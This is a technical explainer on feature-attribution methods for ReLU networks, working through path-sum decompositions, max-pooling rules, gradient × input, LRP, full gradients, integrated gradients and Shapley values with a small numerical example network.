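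It is debatable whether these patterns are errors. They correctly measure sensitivity, because a tiny change to a losing unit has no effect on the output. But Muzellec and colleagues regard the high frequencies as noise, and their method, FORGrad, filters them out of the gradient. They scored maps by how quickly the class probability rises when the highest-ranked pixels are added to a blank image, and how quickly it falls when those pixels are removed. Filtering raised the score of the plain gradient from 0.18 to 0.28 and that of gradient × input from 0.20 to 0.26.

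Muzellec and colleagues had chosen each filter to maximise this same score, although on different images. A second score, which compares the attributions with the effect of replacing random sets of pixels, barely changed. They attribute this to a bias in the second score, which was 0.31 for random maps with high frequencies and only 0.14 for random smooth maps. Both scores are computed by replacing many pixels at once, so they test claims about the effect of removing pixels. A filtered map can score better on these tests while describing sensitivity less exactly.

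Herdt and colleagues found evidence that the grid partly reflects how the network uses its input. They smoothed the gradient at each strided convolution after the first by averaging four slightly shifted copies of it, which left the network's output unchanged. They then computed attributions for hidden layers with DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's value with its value for a baseline input. On average, the score for adding pixels improved by 0.84%, but the score for deleting them was 16.2% worse. They suggest that a network with strided convolutions may rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours, in which case a smoother map hides that difference.

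### How attribution methods divide a pooled value

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backward, with each unit dividing its share among its inputs. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) quotes a version that sends everything arriving at a max-pooling unit to that unit's largest input, and notes that gradient × input does the same. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) explains that DeconvNet, an early method for projecting a unit's activation back onto the image, also depends on the max-pooling layers' record of which inputs were largest.

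*Not Just A Black Box* introduced the first version of DeepLIFT, which follows the same principle. It credits the winner with the entire difference between the pooled value and its baseline value. This works well if the same unit wins for both the input and the baseline, but can give odd results otherwise. In the pooled example, the baseline (1.5, 2.5) gives g1 = 3, g2 = 1 and p = 3, while the input (2, 1) gives g1 = 1, g2 = 2 and p = 2. p falls by 1 because g1 falls, but the rule assigns the −1 to g2, which rises. If the baseline is (1, 3) instead, p still falls by 1 but g2 doesn't change, so the rule divides by zero.

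*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) revised DeepLIFT but, as Ancona and colleagues point out, did not address pooling. The public software uses the ordinary gradient for pooling. With the baseline (1.5, 2.5), the gradient gives g2 a contribution of +1 although the output fell by 1, so the contributions no longer satisfy completeness.

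*ONNXExplainer* assigns a rise in the pooled value to the unit that wins for the actual input, and a fall to the unit that wins for the baseline. In the example, it correctly assigns the −1 to g1. The rule also avoids the division by zero, because the unit it selects always changes in the same direction as the pooled value and by at least as much.

Even with a baseline of zero, attributing the whole output to one unit can be misleading. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper gives the example of min(i1, i2), the smaller of two inputs, where its basic rule attributes the whole output to the smaller input although both are relevant. The paper therefore adds a rule that approximates Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over every order in which the units could be added. For max(g1, g2) at (2, 1), g1 adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/2, and the value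 for g2 is 3/2.

Proportional sharing also credits units other than the maximum. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) describes a rule that divides the gradient in proportion to the units' values, so units with the values 3, 1, 0 and 2 in a window receive 1/2, 1/6, 0 and 1/3 of it. The table compares these ways of dividing p = 2 with the effect of removing each unit.

| Rule | Share of g1 (value 1) | Share of g2 (value 2) |
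|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Proportional to value | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Drop in p when only this unit is set to zero | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows each add up to 2, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. Proportional sharing gives smoother maps because the shares change gradually as one unit overtakes another. But the result is no longer a gradient. At (2, 1) it gives (4/3, −2/3) instead of (2, −2), which understates how sensitive the output is to both inputs. The rule also needs a special case for windows where every value is zero.

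Zimmermann and Loho tried two treatments of pooling in their split networks. One preserves the mathematical properties of the two parts, and the other picks whichever unit won in the original network. On VGG16, versions with this winner rule scored best on some measures, such as whether the map's highest point fell on the object, and versions without it scored best on others. The versions also differed in the layer they explained, so the scores do not show which treatment of pooling is better.

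## How is the output written as a sum over active paths?

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products of entries, one for each way of following an index from the first matrix to the last. Multiplying out the effective weights W(x) therefore splits the output into a sum of terms, one for each path through the network.

### From the matrix product to paths

Take a network with two hidden layers, one output and no biases. With the gate matrices D1 and D2, its output is

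f(x) = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1·x.

Let i stand for an input, j for a unit in the first hidden layer and k for a unit in the second. The gates are s1(j) and s2(k), and the weights are w1(j, i), w2(k, j) and w3(k). The layers compute

h(j) = s1(j) · Σi w1(j, i)·x(i)

g(k) = s2(k) · Σj w2(k, j)·h(j)

f(x) = Σk w3(k)·g(k).

Substituting each line into the next and moving all the factors inside the sums gives

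f(x) = Σk Σj Σi [s1(j)·s2(k)] · [w1(j, i)·w2(k, j)·w3(k)] · x(i).

Each choice of i, j and k gives a path from input i through units j and k to the output. The first bracket is 1 if both gates are open, which makes the path active, and 0 otherwise. The second bracket is the path weight. The output is therefore the sum, over active paths, of each path's weight times its input value. Each further hidden layer adds one sum, one gate and one weight.

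In *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, Balduzzi (2016) used path sums to study training and described a ReLU network as a linear network whose gates select a subnetwork for each input. In *GLAI*, Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2025) used the expansion above to prove the formula for any number of layers.

The gradient follows directly. Inside a linear region the gates are constant, so differentiating with respect to x(i) removes every term that starts at another input and strips x(i) from the rest:

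∂f/∂x(i) = the sum of the weights of the active paths that start at input i.

The same rule applies to hidden units. Balduzzi shows that the output's sensitivity to a hidden unit is the summed weight of the active paths from that unit to the output.

### Biases as paths that start inside the network

Each bias also starts paths at its unit, and such a path is active if that unit's gate and all later gates on the path are open. In the effective bias b(x), the term W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 expands into the paths that start at first-layer biases, and W3·D2·b2 into those that start at second-layer biases. The output bias b3 is a path with no connections and is always active.

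For a path that starts at a bias, the usual convention counts the bias as a factor in the path weight and sets the starting value to 1. Mestre and colleagues get the same terms by adding an input that is always 1, plus an extra unit in each layer to carry the 1 forward. Under either convention, a bias path adds nothing to the gradient because its starting value is constant.

### The small network at (2, 1)

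The small network has eight paths from its inputs and one from its only bias, the −1 in g1.

| Path to y | Weights multiplied | Path weight | Starting value | Active at (2, 1)? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, h1, g1 | 1·1·2 | 2 | 2 | yes | 4 |
| x1, h2, g1 | 1·(−1)·2 | −2 | 2 | yes | −4 |
| x1, h2, g2 | 1·2·1 | 2 | 2 | yes | 4 |
| x1, h3, g2 | (−1)·1·1 | −1 | 2 | no | 0 |
| x2, h1, g1 | 1·1·2 | 2 | 1 | yes | 2 |
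| x2, h2, g1 | (−1)·(−1)·2 | 2 | 1 | yes | 2 |
| x2, h2, g2 | (−1)·2·1 | −2 | 1 | yes | −2 |
| x2, h3, g2 | 1·1·1 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| bias of g1 | (−1)·2 | −2 | 1 | yes | −2 |

The positive contributions total 12 and the negative ones −8, so the output is 4. The active path weights sum to 2 − 2 + 2 = 2 for x1 and 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 for x2, so the gradient is (2, 2), as before.

Many of the terms in this sum cancel, especially at h2. The four active paths through h2 contribute −4, 4, 2 and −2, which add up to zero. A small change in h2 doesn't affect the output here, because it changes 2·g1 and g2 by equal and opposite amounts. The gradient and the output don't show this cancellation, so someone who saw only those numbers might conclude that h2 was switched off.

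The path weights in the table are the same for every input, and only the "active" column changes. At (1, 2), for example, h2 is closed and h3 is open. The active weights are 2 and −1 for x1 and 2 and 1 for x2, which gives the gradient (1, 3) for that region. At (2, 0.5), where g1 is about to close, the five paths that pass through g1 or start at its bias contribute 4, −4, 1, 1 and −2. These sum to 0, so the output doesn't jump when the paths become inactive.

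### Skip connections and max pooling

Real networks are less tidy than this. In a residual network such as ResNet, skip connections carry values past some of the layers, so paths have different lengths. Gonon and colleagues prove a version of the formula for any network whose connections never form a loop and whose units are linear, ReLU or max-pooling units:

output = ⟨Φ(θ), A(θ, x)(x, 1)⟩.

θ is the set of all weights and biases, and Φ(θ), the "path-lifting", is the list of all path weights. The matrix A(θ, x) has a row for every path, a column for every input and one more column for the biases. If a path is active, its row has a single 1, in the column where the path starts, and zeros elsewhere. If the path is inactive, its row is all zeros. Multiplying A by the input with a 1 appended gives the starting value of each active path and a zero for each inactive one. The angle brackets mean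 multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

For the small network, with the paths in the order of the table,

Φ = (2, −2, 2, −1, 2, 2, −2, 1, −2)

A(x, 1) = (2, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1),

and the sum of the nine products is again 4.

The proof goes through the units in the order in which the network computes them. Suppose the formula already holds for every unit that feeds into a unit v. A path that ends at v either starts at v's own bias or extends a path to an earlier unit by one connection. The formula for v then follows from multiplying the earlier sums by the connecting weights and by v's gate. The network does not have to be arranged in layers. If the small network had a direct connection from x1 to y with weight 3, the list would gain a path with no gates. This path would contribute 6 to the output at (2, 1) and add 3 to the derivative with respect to x1 everywhere.

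A path through a max-pooling unit is active only if it enters through the unit's largest input. In the pooled version of the small network, where p = max(g1, g2), g2 is larger than g1 at (2, 1). The pooling unit therefore closes every path through g1, including the bias path, even though the ReLU gates on these paths are all open. Two active paths remain, x1–h2–g2 with weight 2 and x2–h2–g2 with weight −2. They contribute 4 and −2, so p = 2.

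Average pooling needs no special rule, and neither does batch normalization, which rescales a unit's values and is linear after training. The theorem does not cover transformer attention or smooth variants of ReLU such as SiLU.

### Path weights survive rescaling

If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network still computes the same function. The individual weights change, but every path through the unit contains one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the two factors cancel. They also cancel on paths that start at the unit's bias. The gates stay the same because multiplying a pre-activation by a positive number preserves its sign.

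In the small network, multiplying the incoming weights of h2 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises its value at (2, 1) from 1 to 10 and changes the outgoing weights from −1 and 2 to −0.1 and 0.2. The path x1–h2–g2 still has the weight 10·0.2·1 = 2. A unit's value or the size of a single weight is therefore a poor guide to importance, because either can be made arbitrarily large without changing the output.

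This matters for pruning, which removes the weights that seem least important. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) scored each weight by summing the absolute weights of all paths that contain it. They pruned a ResNet18 image classifier by this score and, separately, by the size of each weight, removing between 10% and 80% of the weights and retraining. The two methods reached the same accuracy. When the researchers randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, the path score still led to the same weights being removed, but pruning by size removed different ones and accuracy dropped sharply.

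### Counting paths without listing them

In a fully connected network with equally wide hidden layers, the number of paths from the inputs to one output is

number of inputs × width^(number of hidden layers).

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) includes a network that classifies 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 128 units and only about 150,000 weights, but it has 784 × 128⁴, or about 210 billion, paths to each output. Even if only half the units in each hidden layer were open, about 13 billion of these paths would be active.

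Backpropagation avoids the list because paths share their later parts. Once we know the summed weight of all the active paths from each unit in one layer to the output, we can get the sums for the layer below with one multiplication per connection. In the small network at (2, 1), the calculation runs as follows:

- From g1 the sum is 2, and from g2 it is 1.
- From h1 it is 1·2 = 2. From h2 it is (−1)·2 + 2·1 = 0. The gate of h3 is closed, so it passes on 0.
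- From x1 it is 1·2 + 1·0 + (−1)·0 = 2, and from x2 it is 1·2 + (−1)·0 + 1·0 = 2.

The second step adds the values of the two routes onward from h2 into a single value, which is zero. The inputs therefore receive the correct totals, but the individual paths cannot be recovered from them. For the digit network, this procedure takes about 150,000 multiplications per output.

We can compute the path norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the path weights, with a similar shortcut. We replace every weight and bias with its absolute value, set every input to 1, and run the network forward once. The small network then has h = (2, 2, 2), g = (5, 6) and y = 16, which is also the sum of the nine absolute path weights in the table. Gonon and colleagues point out that with max pooling, this works only after replacing each maximum with a sum.

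The path norm limits how steep the function can be. If no input changes by more than 1, the output of the small network cannot change by more than 16. The true limit is 4. The path norm gives a higher limit because it treats all paths as active together and ignores the cancellation between positive and negative weights. The gap is far larger for larger networks. Gonon and colleagues computed a path norm of about 10³⁰ for a trained ResNet18, and for deeper ResNets the number was too large for 32-bit arithmetic. They had hoped to use the path norm to bound the network's error on new images, but it would have had to be around 10 for that.

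Keeping the signs and the gates gives much sharper results. In *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) asked when a ReLU network computes a convex function, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The standard way to guarantee convexity is to make all weights after the first layer non-negative, but they show that this is stricter than necessary. The sum over active paths from a unit to the output needs only to be non-negative at each border where only that unit's gate flips.

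In their example, one first-layer unit has two onward paths, with weights −1 and 2. Wherever that unit's gate flips by itself, the path with weight −1 is active only if the path with weight 2 is too. The weights of the active paths therefore sum to 0, 2 or 1, and the function is convex despite the negative weight. They also prove that no network built by the standard recipe with the same layer sizes can compute this function.

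### Why the sum is not a linear model

With Φ fixed and everything else collected in a list of starting values, the formula looks like a linear model with one coefficient per path, but each feature is an input multiplied by the gates along a path, and those gates depend on all the inputs.

Suppose x1 drops from 2 to 0 while x2 stays at 1. The paths from x1 contribute 4 in the table, so subtracting them predicts an output of 0. The actual output is 1, because lowering x1 also switches all four paths from x2. The three that were active close, because h2 turns off and the pre-activation of g1 falls to zero. The fourth, through h3, opens and contributes the whole output.

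The path sum also has no term for how one input helps keep the gates open on another input's paths. At (2, 1), the contributions of the paths from x2 through h2 count entirely toward x2, even though those paths are active only because x1 is larger than x2.

The gates also depend on the weights. While the gates stay fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights and is linear in any one weight with the others held constant. Lowering the bias of g1 from −1 to −3 closes g1 partway through the change, which removes all the paths through g1 and leaves an output of 2. If g1 had stayed open, the bias path's contribution would have changed from −2 to −6 and the output from 4 to 0.

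### Training the gates and the weights separately

In an ordinary ReLU network, the same weights determine both the gates and the path weights. Lakshminarayanan and Singh separated the two with two networks of the same architecture. The first network computes the gates from the input. The second receives the same input but uses the first network's gates instead of its own, so its weights supply the path weights. They always trained the second network from random weights and varied how they treated the first.

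In two setups the gates stayed fixed, taken from an untrained network in one and from a fully trained ReLU network in the other. In a third, both networks learned together. An ordinary gate has a derivative of zero wherever the derivative exists, so gradient descent could not have trained the gate network directly. The third setup therefore used a smooth gate that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

The table gives the test accuracies, in per cent, of networks trained with the Adam optimizer. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last network averages each feature over the whole image before classifying the image.

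| Network and data | Fixed random gates | Gates learned in a separate network | Fixed gates from a trained network | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 96.02 | 98.22 | 97.82 | 98.14 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 64.86 | 69.45 | 71.40 | 72.43 |
| Convolutional with averaging, CIFAR-10 | 67.09 | 77.12 | 79.68 | 80.32 |

With gates from a trained network, new weights recovered nearly all of the original accuracy. The gates also improved gradually during training. When Lakshminarayanan and Singh copied them from the averaging network after 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the new weights reached about 72% accuracy. Copying them after 60 epochs raised this to 79.43%. They conclude that "almost all useful information is stored in the gates".

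The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The second network learned from the full set of labelled images, so the experiment shows only that good gates are enough when the weights can be retrained. The original weights may have held much of the same information. Random gates already gave 67% on a task where guessing gives 10%, and the experiments did not include the reverse case of learned gates with fixed random weights. The recovery was also less complete with plain stochastic gradient descent, where the convolutional network without averaging reached 63.06% with copied gates and 67.02% as an ordinary ReLU network. The networks were small, and all the accuracies are somewhat optimistic because they average the best test result from each of five runs.

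The experiments do support the weaker claim that learning which paths are active is an important part of training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh connect this to a measure of similarity between inputs. In a fully connected network, two inputs that share 40 open units in each of four hidden layers share 40⁴, or 2.56 million, active paths from every input unit. Their similarity is this count multiplied by the inner product of the two inputs, so training the gates changes which inputs are similar. Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that, in the limit of very wide layers, a network with fixed gates and independent random starting weights learns as a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between examples. The kernel equals their similarity measure up to a constant factor.

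Mestre and colleagues observed that the set of active paths settles earlier in training than the weights do, and they based a training method, GLAI, on this. GLAI trains a small ReLU network briefly, freezes it, and uses it only to decide which paths are active. It then gives every path its own weight and trains these weights directly. The path weights are independent, whereas in an ordinary network changing one connection changes every path that uses it. With the gates frozen, the output is linear in the path weights, though still not in the input.

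In tests, GLAI served as the final part of six larger models whose other layers stayed fixed. It trained 1.92 times as fast on average as an ordinary ReLU network of similar size, but the results varied widely. On a text-classification task, GLAI was 3.5 times as fast and slightly more accurate, at 97.89% compared with 97.70%. On a task with only a few examples per class, it was slightly slower and less accurate, at 48.33% compared with 52.50%, with large variation between runs.

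It is hard to tell how much of the speed-up comes from freezing the gates, because Mestre and colleagues trained GLAI's path weights with Adam and the ordinary networks with plain stochastic gradient descent. They also used different amounts of weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. On photographs of pets, GLAI scored 90.75% and the ordinary network 88.05%, but a purely linear classifier scored 90.57%, so the gates added almost nothing there.

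All six replaced networks had a single hidden layer. GLAI stores a weight for each path it keeps, so it loses the efficiency of backpropagation, and the number of paths soon becomes unmanageable as layers are added. Mestre and colleagues calculate that, for a network with four hidden layers of 128 units, GLAI could keep only about 4 of every 100,000 paths if it had to match the ordinary network's size, even after halving the width of each layer.

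## What do gradient × input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients compute?

The path sum splits the output into contributions from paths that start at inputs and paths that start at biases. Gradient × input keeps only the contributions from input paths. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) looks quite different but gives the same attributions in a ReLU network. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input, so it also depends on paths that are active only on part of that line.

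### Gradient × input leaves out the bias paths

Gradient × input multiplies each input value by the output's derivative with respect to it, which gives the total contribution of the active paths from that input. In the small network at (2, 1), the paths from x1 contribute 4 and those from x2 contribute 2. These attributions add up to 6, but the output is 4 because the bias path contributes −2.

In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − b(x), where b(x) is the effective bias. Completeness with a zero baseline requires a total of f(x) − f(0), so the sum is off by b(x) − f(0). This gap equals the effective bias when f(0) is zero, as in the small network. A linear model has no gap, because its constant term is the same at x and at zero.

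Because gradient × input omits bias contributions, its attributions can jump while the output barely changes. It gives (4, −0.98) at (2, 0.49) and (4, 1.02) at (2, 0.51), although the output is 3.02 at both points. Between them, g1 opens and its bias path starts to contribute −2, which offsets the jump in x2's attribution.

In an extreme case, the biases produce the whole output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the ReLU is closed, so no active path starts at x, and both the gradient and gradient × input are zero, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Because of this effect, called saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that gradients violate the basic requirement that a feature must get a nonzero attribution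 if it is the only one that differs from the baseline and the output differs too.

### Why basic LRP gives the same attributions

The score that LRP passes backward is known as relevance, and it starts as the output's value. Under the basic rule, known as ε-LRP, each unit divides its relevance in proportion to the terms that make up its pre-activation. If unit j has the pre-activation z(j) = Σi w(j, i)·a(i) + b(j) and the relevance R(j), it passes to unit i below it

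R(j) · w(j, i)·a(i) / z(j).

The bias keeps the share R(j)·b(j)/z(j). A small number ε, added to z(j) with the same sign, prevents division by zero.

In the small network at (2, 1), the output's relevance of 4 splits into 2 for g1 and 2 for g2. The pre-activation of g1 is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, with terms from h1, h2 and the bias in that order, so its relevance of 2 splits into 6 for h1, −2 for h2 and −2 for the bias. All of g2's relevance goes to h2, which then has a total of −2 + 2 = 0. The 6 at h1 splits between x1 and x2 in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives (4, 2), the same as gradient × input.

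To prove that this always happens, we show that each unit's relevance equals its value times the derivative of the output with respect to that value, R(j) = a(j)·∂f/∂a(j). This is true of the output itself, where the derivative is 1. Suppose it is true of every unit j in some layer. A unit i in the layer below then receives

R(i) = Σj [w(j, i)·a(i)/z(j)] · a(j)·∂f/∂a(j)

= a(i) · Σj w(j, i) · [a(j)/z(j)] · ∂f/∂a(j).

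The ratio a(j)/z(j) is a ReLU's output divided by its input. It is 1 for an open unit and 0 for a closed one, so it equals both the gate and the ReLU's derivative. The sum in the second line is therefore the chain rule for ∂f/∂a(i), which gives R(i) = a(i)·∂f/∂a(i). At the input layer, this is gradient × input.

Ancona and colleagues present the result as a change to the path sum. They replace the derivative of each nonlinear function with another factor, which for ε-LRP is the function's output divided by its input. The proof requires three conditions:

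- The output-to-input ratio must equal the derivative, as it does for ReLU and leaky ReLU. A sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has a derivative of about 0.25 at z = 0.01 but a ratio of about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that with sigmoid units, ε-LRP concentrated the attribution on a few features and failed to give meaningful maps.
- The stabiliser ε must be negligible. It multiplies what an open unit passes on by z/(z + ε), so a unit whose pre-activation is as small as ε loses half its relevance.
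- The bias must take its share. If the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, the other terms absorb that share. In the small network, g1 would then pass 3 to h1 and −1 to h2, and the final attributions would be (4, 0).

The proof covers max pooling if each pooling unit passes all its relevance to its largest input. LRP rules that treat positive and negative terms differently do not satisfy the proof's conditions and give different results.

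Sundararajan and colleagues criticise LRP because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2) are equal whenever x2 is not negative. At (3, 1), the rule without a share for the bias gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second, but when the bias takes its share, both networks get (3, −1). The criticism doesn't apply to the version of LRP that equals gradient × input, because a gradient depends only on the function, though that version does have the saturation problem.

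### Reporting the bias contributions separately

One response to the gap is to report the missing terms. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that for any ReLU network

f(x) = ∇x f · x + ∇b f · b,

where b lists all the biases and ∇b f the output's derivatives with respect to them. They call the two sets of terms together the "full gradient". In the small network, the derivative with respect to the bias of g1 is 2 and the bias is −1, so the formula gives 4 + 2 − 2 = 4.

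The proof starts with a network without biases. Multiplying its input by 1 + δ, for a small positive δ, multiplies its output by 1 + δ, so the output changes by δ·f(x). This change also equals δ·∇f·x, by the definition of the gradient, so f(x) = ∇f·x. The proof then adds biases as the weights of extra inputs that always equal 1. Each bias term is the total contribution of the bias paths that start at one unit. Batch normalization also adds bias terms, because it subtracts a running average. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

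They also prove that a saliency map with one number per feature cannot have both of two properties they consider desirable. The first is that within a linear region, the map depends only on that region's weights and bias. The second is completeness, in the broad sense that the output can be recovered from the map and the input. With D features, a region's formula has D + 1 numbers (D weights and a bias), but the map has only D, so some regions with different formulas must get the same map. This counting argument relies on the unstated assumption that the map varies continuously with the weights and bias, since otherwise one number could encode two.

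In the saturation example at x = 2, the full gradient assigns 1 to the outer bias and 0 to the bias inside the closed ReLU. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this to choosing a baseline. The terms sum exactly to the output, but they don't show that the output depends on x having passed 1, so we can't use them to determine how removing x would change the output.

A list with a term for every unit is also hard to read. In a convolutional network each bias applies at every position, so its contributions form an image. Srinivas and Fleuret derive a saliency map, FullGrad, from the full gradient by taking the absolute values of these images, rescaling them, enlarging them to the input's size and adding them to the gradient × input map. The resulting map no longer satisfies completeness. As *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes, FullGrad also discards the biases of fully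 connected layers, which have no position in the image.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad on VGG16 by blacking out the pixels with the lowest scores. This changed the output less with FullGrad's scores than with those from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and two other methods. In a second test, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from a set of small photographs and retrained a classifier, whose accuracy fell most with FullGrad. However, performance depends heavily on how the maps are processed. The standard version ignores the signs of the scores, so it did poorly on a task that involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels. A version that keeps the signs did much better on this task but worse on the two main tests.

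### Integrated gradients as an average over regions

For an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the integrated gradient of feature i as

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) at x′ + α(x − x′) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. Because the gradient is constant within each region, the integral becomes a sum with one term per region crossed:

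IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · Σr (fraction of the line in region r) · (derivative in region r).

On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) in the small network, the gradient is (2, −2) for the first half, where x2 is below 0.5, and (2, 2) for the second half. The average gradient is therefore (2, 0). Multiplying it by the changes of 2 and 1 in x1 and x2 gives the attributions (4, 0), which add up to the output difference of 4.

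Completeness holds because the output is continuous and changes on each piece of the line by the gradient times the step. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying by the input change of 2 gives x the full attribution of 1.

Integrated gradients can also be written as a sum over input paths, where each path contributes its weight times the change in its input times the fraction of the line on which the path is active. In the example, paths through g1 count half and the others that are active at (2, 1) count fully. This gives 2 − 2 + 4 = 4 for x1 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for x2. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity to score individual paths.

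Integrated gradients has no separate bias term because it divides the bias among the features. Whenever the line crosses a border, the effective bias jumps by exactly the amount that keeps the output continuous. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients equals gradient × input plus these jumps. Each feature's share of a jump is minus the change in the derivative with respect to that feature, times the feature's value at the border. In the example, the line crosses the border of g1 at (1, 0.5), where the gradient changes by (0, 4). The effective bias jumps by −4·0.5 = −2, all of which goes to x2. The attributions therefore change from (4, 2) under gradient × input to (4, 0) under integrated gradients.

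Attributions from integrated gradients can therefore change within a single region. Wherever x1 > x2 > 0.5 in the small network, the gradient is (2, 2), but integrated gradients gives (2·x1, 2·x2 − 2). The attribution of x2 is −0.5 at (2, 0.75) and +1 at (2, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret call this behaviour counter-intuitive. In their example, a function has the gradient (3, 1) at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), but integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the first point and (10, 6) at the second, so the ranking of the features reverses. This is a fault only if the attributions are meant to describe sensitivity at the input. They describe how the output changes along the line from the baseline, and a longer line has a different share of its length in each region.

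DeepLIFT approximates this average in one backward pass by replacing each gate with the unit's average slope between baseline and input. For g1, the pre-activation rises from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1/2. The result is again (4, 0). DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can disagree when several gates on one path switch along the line, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between the two methods on most of their tasks, especially with simple models.

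### Training networks without biases

Another way to deal with the bias gap is to remove the biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, observe that a ReLU network without biases satisfies f(kx) = k·f(x) for every k ≥ 0. Scaling the input by k > 0 scales every pre-activation by k, so the ReLU gates and max-pooling winners don't change. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to x, and gradient × input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

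Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. The table shows, in percent, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's top five predictions) and the average relative difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
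|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 | 79.0 | 1.2 |
| VGG16 | 90.44 | 90.25 | 97.8 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56 | 91.12 | 93.8 | 0.0 |

The small remaining differences come from approximating the integral numerically. In the ordinary networks, the two methods gave very different attributions.

Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal. This is fair for VGG16, but the ResNet-50 variant's error rate rose from 7.44% to 8.88%, about a fifth more mistakes. They recommend checking the loss of accuracy for each new model.

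The main benefit of removing the biases is speed, since one gradient replaces the roughly 128 that Hesse and colleagues needed to approximate the integral. This matters most when a training procedure computes attributions at every step, for instance to discourage a network from relying on the wrong features. Hesse and colleagues estimate that a competing method with 32 samples per step would take about 130 times as long to train a ResNet-50. The networks without biases also kept their accuracy when the contrast of the images was lowered, whereas an ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy.

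Removing the biases from an existing network changes its function, so the new network's attributions do not explain the original. Without its bias, the small network would output 6 at (2, 1) instead of 4. Gradient × input would still give (4, 2), which would now be complete because it sums to the output. A network without biases must also output zero for an all-zero input, and that input is the only baseline for gradient × input. Features with values near zero therefore tend to get small attributions, even when it is important that they are near zero.

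### Which question does each method answer?

Shapley values also divide the whole output among the features. Each feature's value is its effect averaged over every order of switching the features on. For the small network with a zero baseline, the calculation uses four outputs: f(0, 0) = 0, f(2, 0) = 4, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(2, 1) = 4.

- If x1 changes first, it adds 4 − 0 = 4, and x2 then adds 4 − 4 = 0.
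- If x2 changes first, it adds 1 − 0 = 1, and x1 then adds 4 − 1 = 3.
- The averages are (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 for x1 and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for x2.

The table compares the methods at (2, 1), with the zero baseline where a method needs one.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | – | How fast does the output change with each feature here? |
| Gradient × input, basic LRP | 4 | 2 | 6 | What do the active paths from each feature contribute? |
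| Integrated gradients | 4 | 0 | 4 | How much does each feature change the output as all features grow in proportion from zero? |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | How much does each feature change the output on average when the features switch on one at a time? |
| Setting one feature to zero | 3 | 0 | 3 | How much would the output fall without this feature? |

x2 influences the output even though integrated gradients assigns it zero. Its growth lowers the output by 1 on the first half of the line and raises it by 1 on the second half, so the two effects cancel. The gradient, which is 2, measures the effect of a slight increase in x2.

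Sundararajan and colleagues use axioms to argue for integrated gradients. Besides completeness, they require that equivalent networks get the same attributions, that a feature that doesn't affect the output gets zero, and that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions. Methods that integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input satisfy all four axioms. Of the methods that use a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable features equally.

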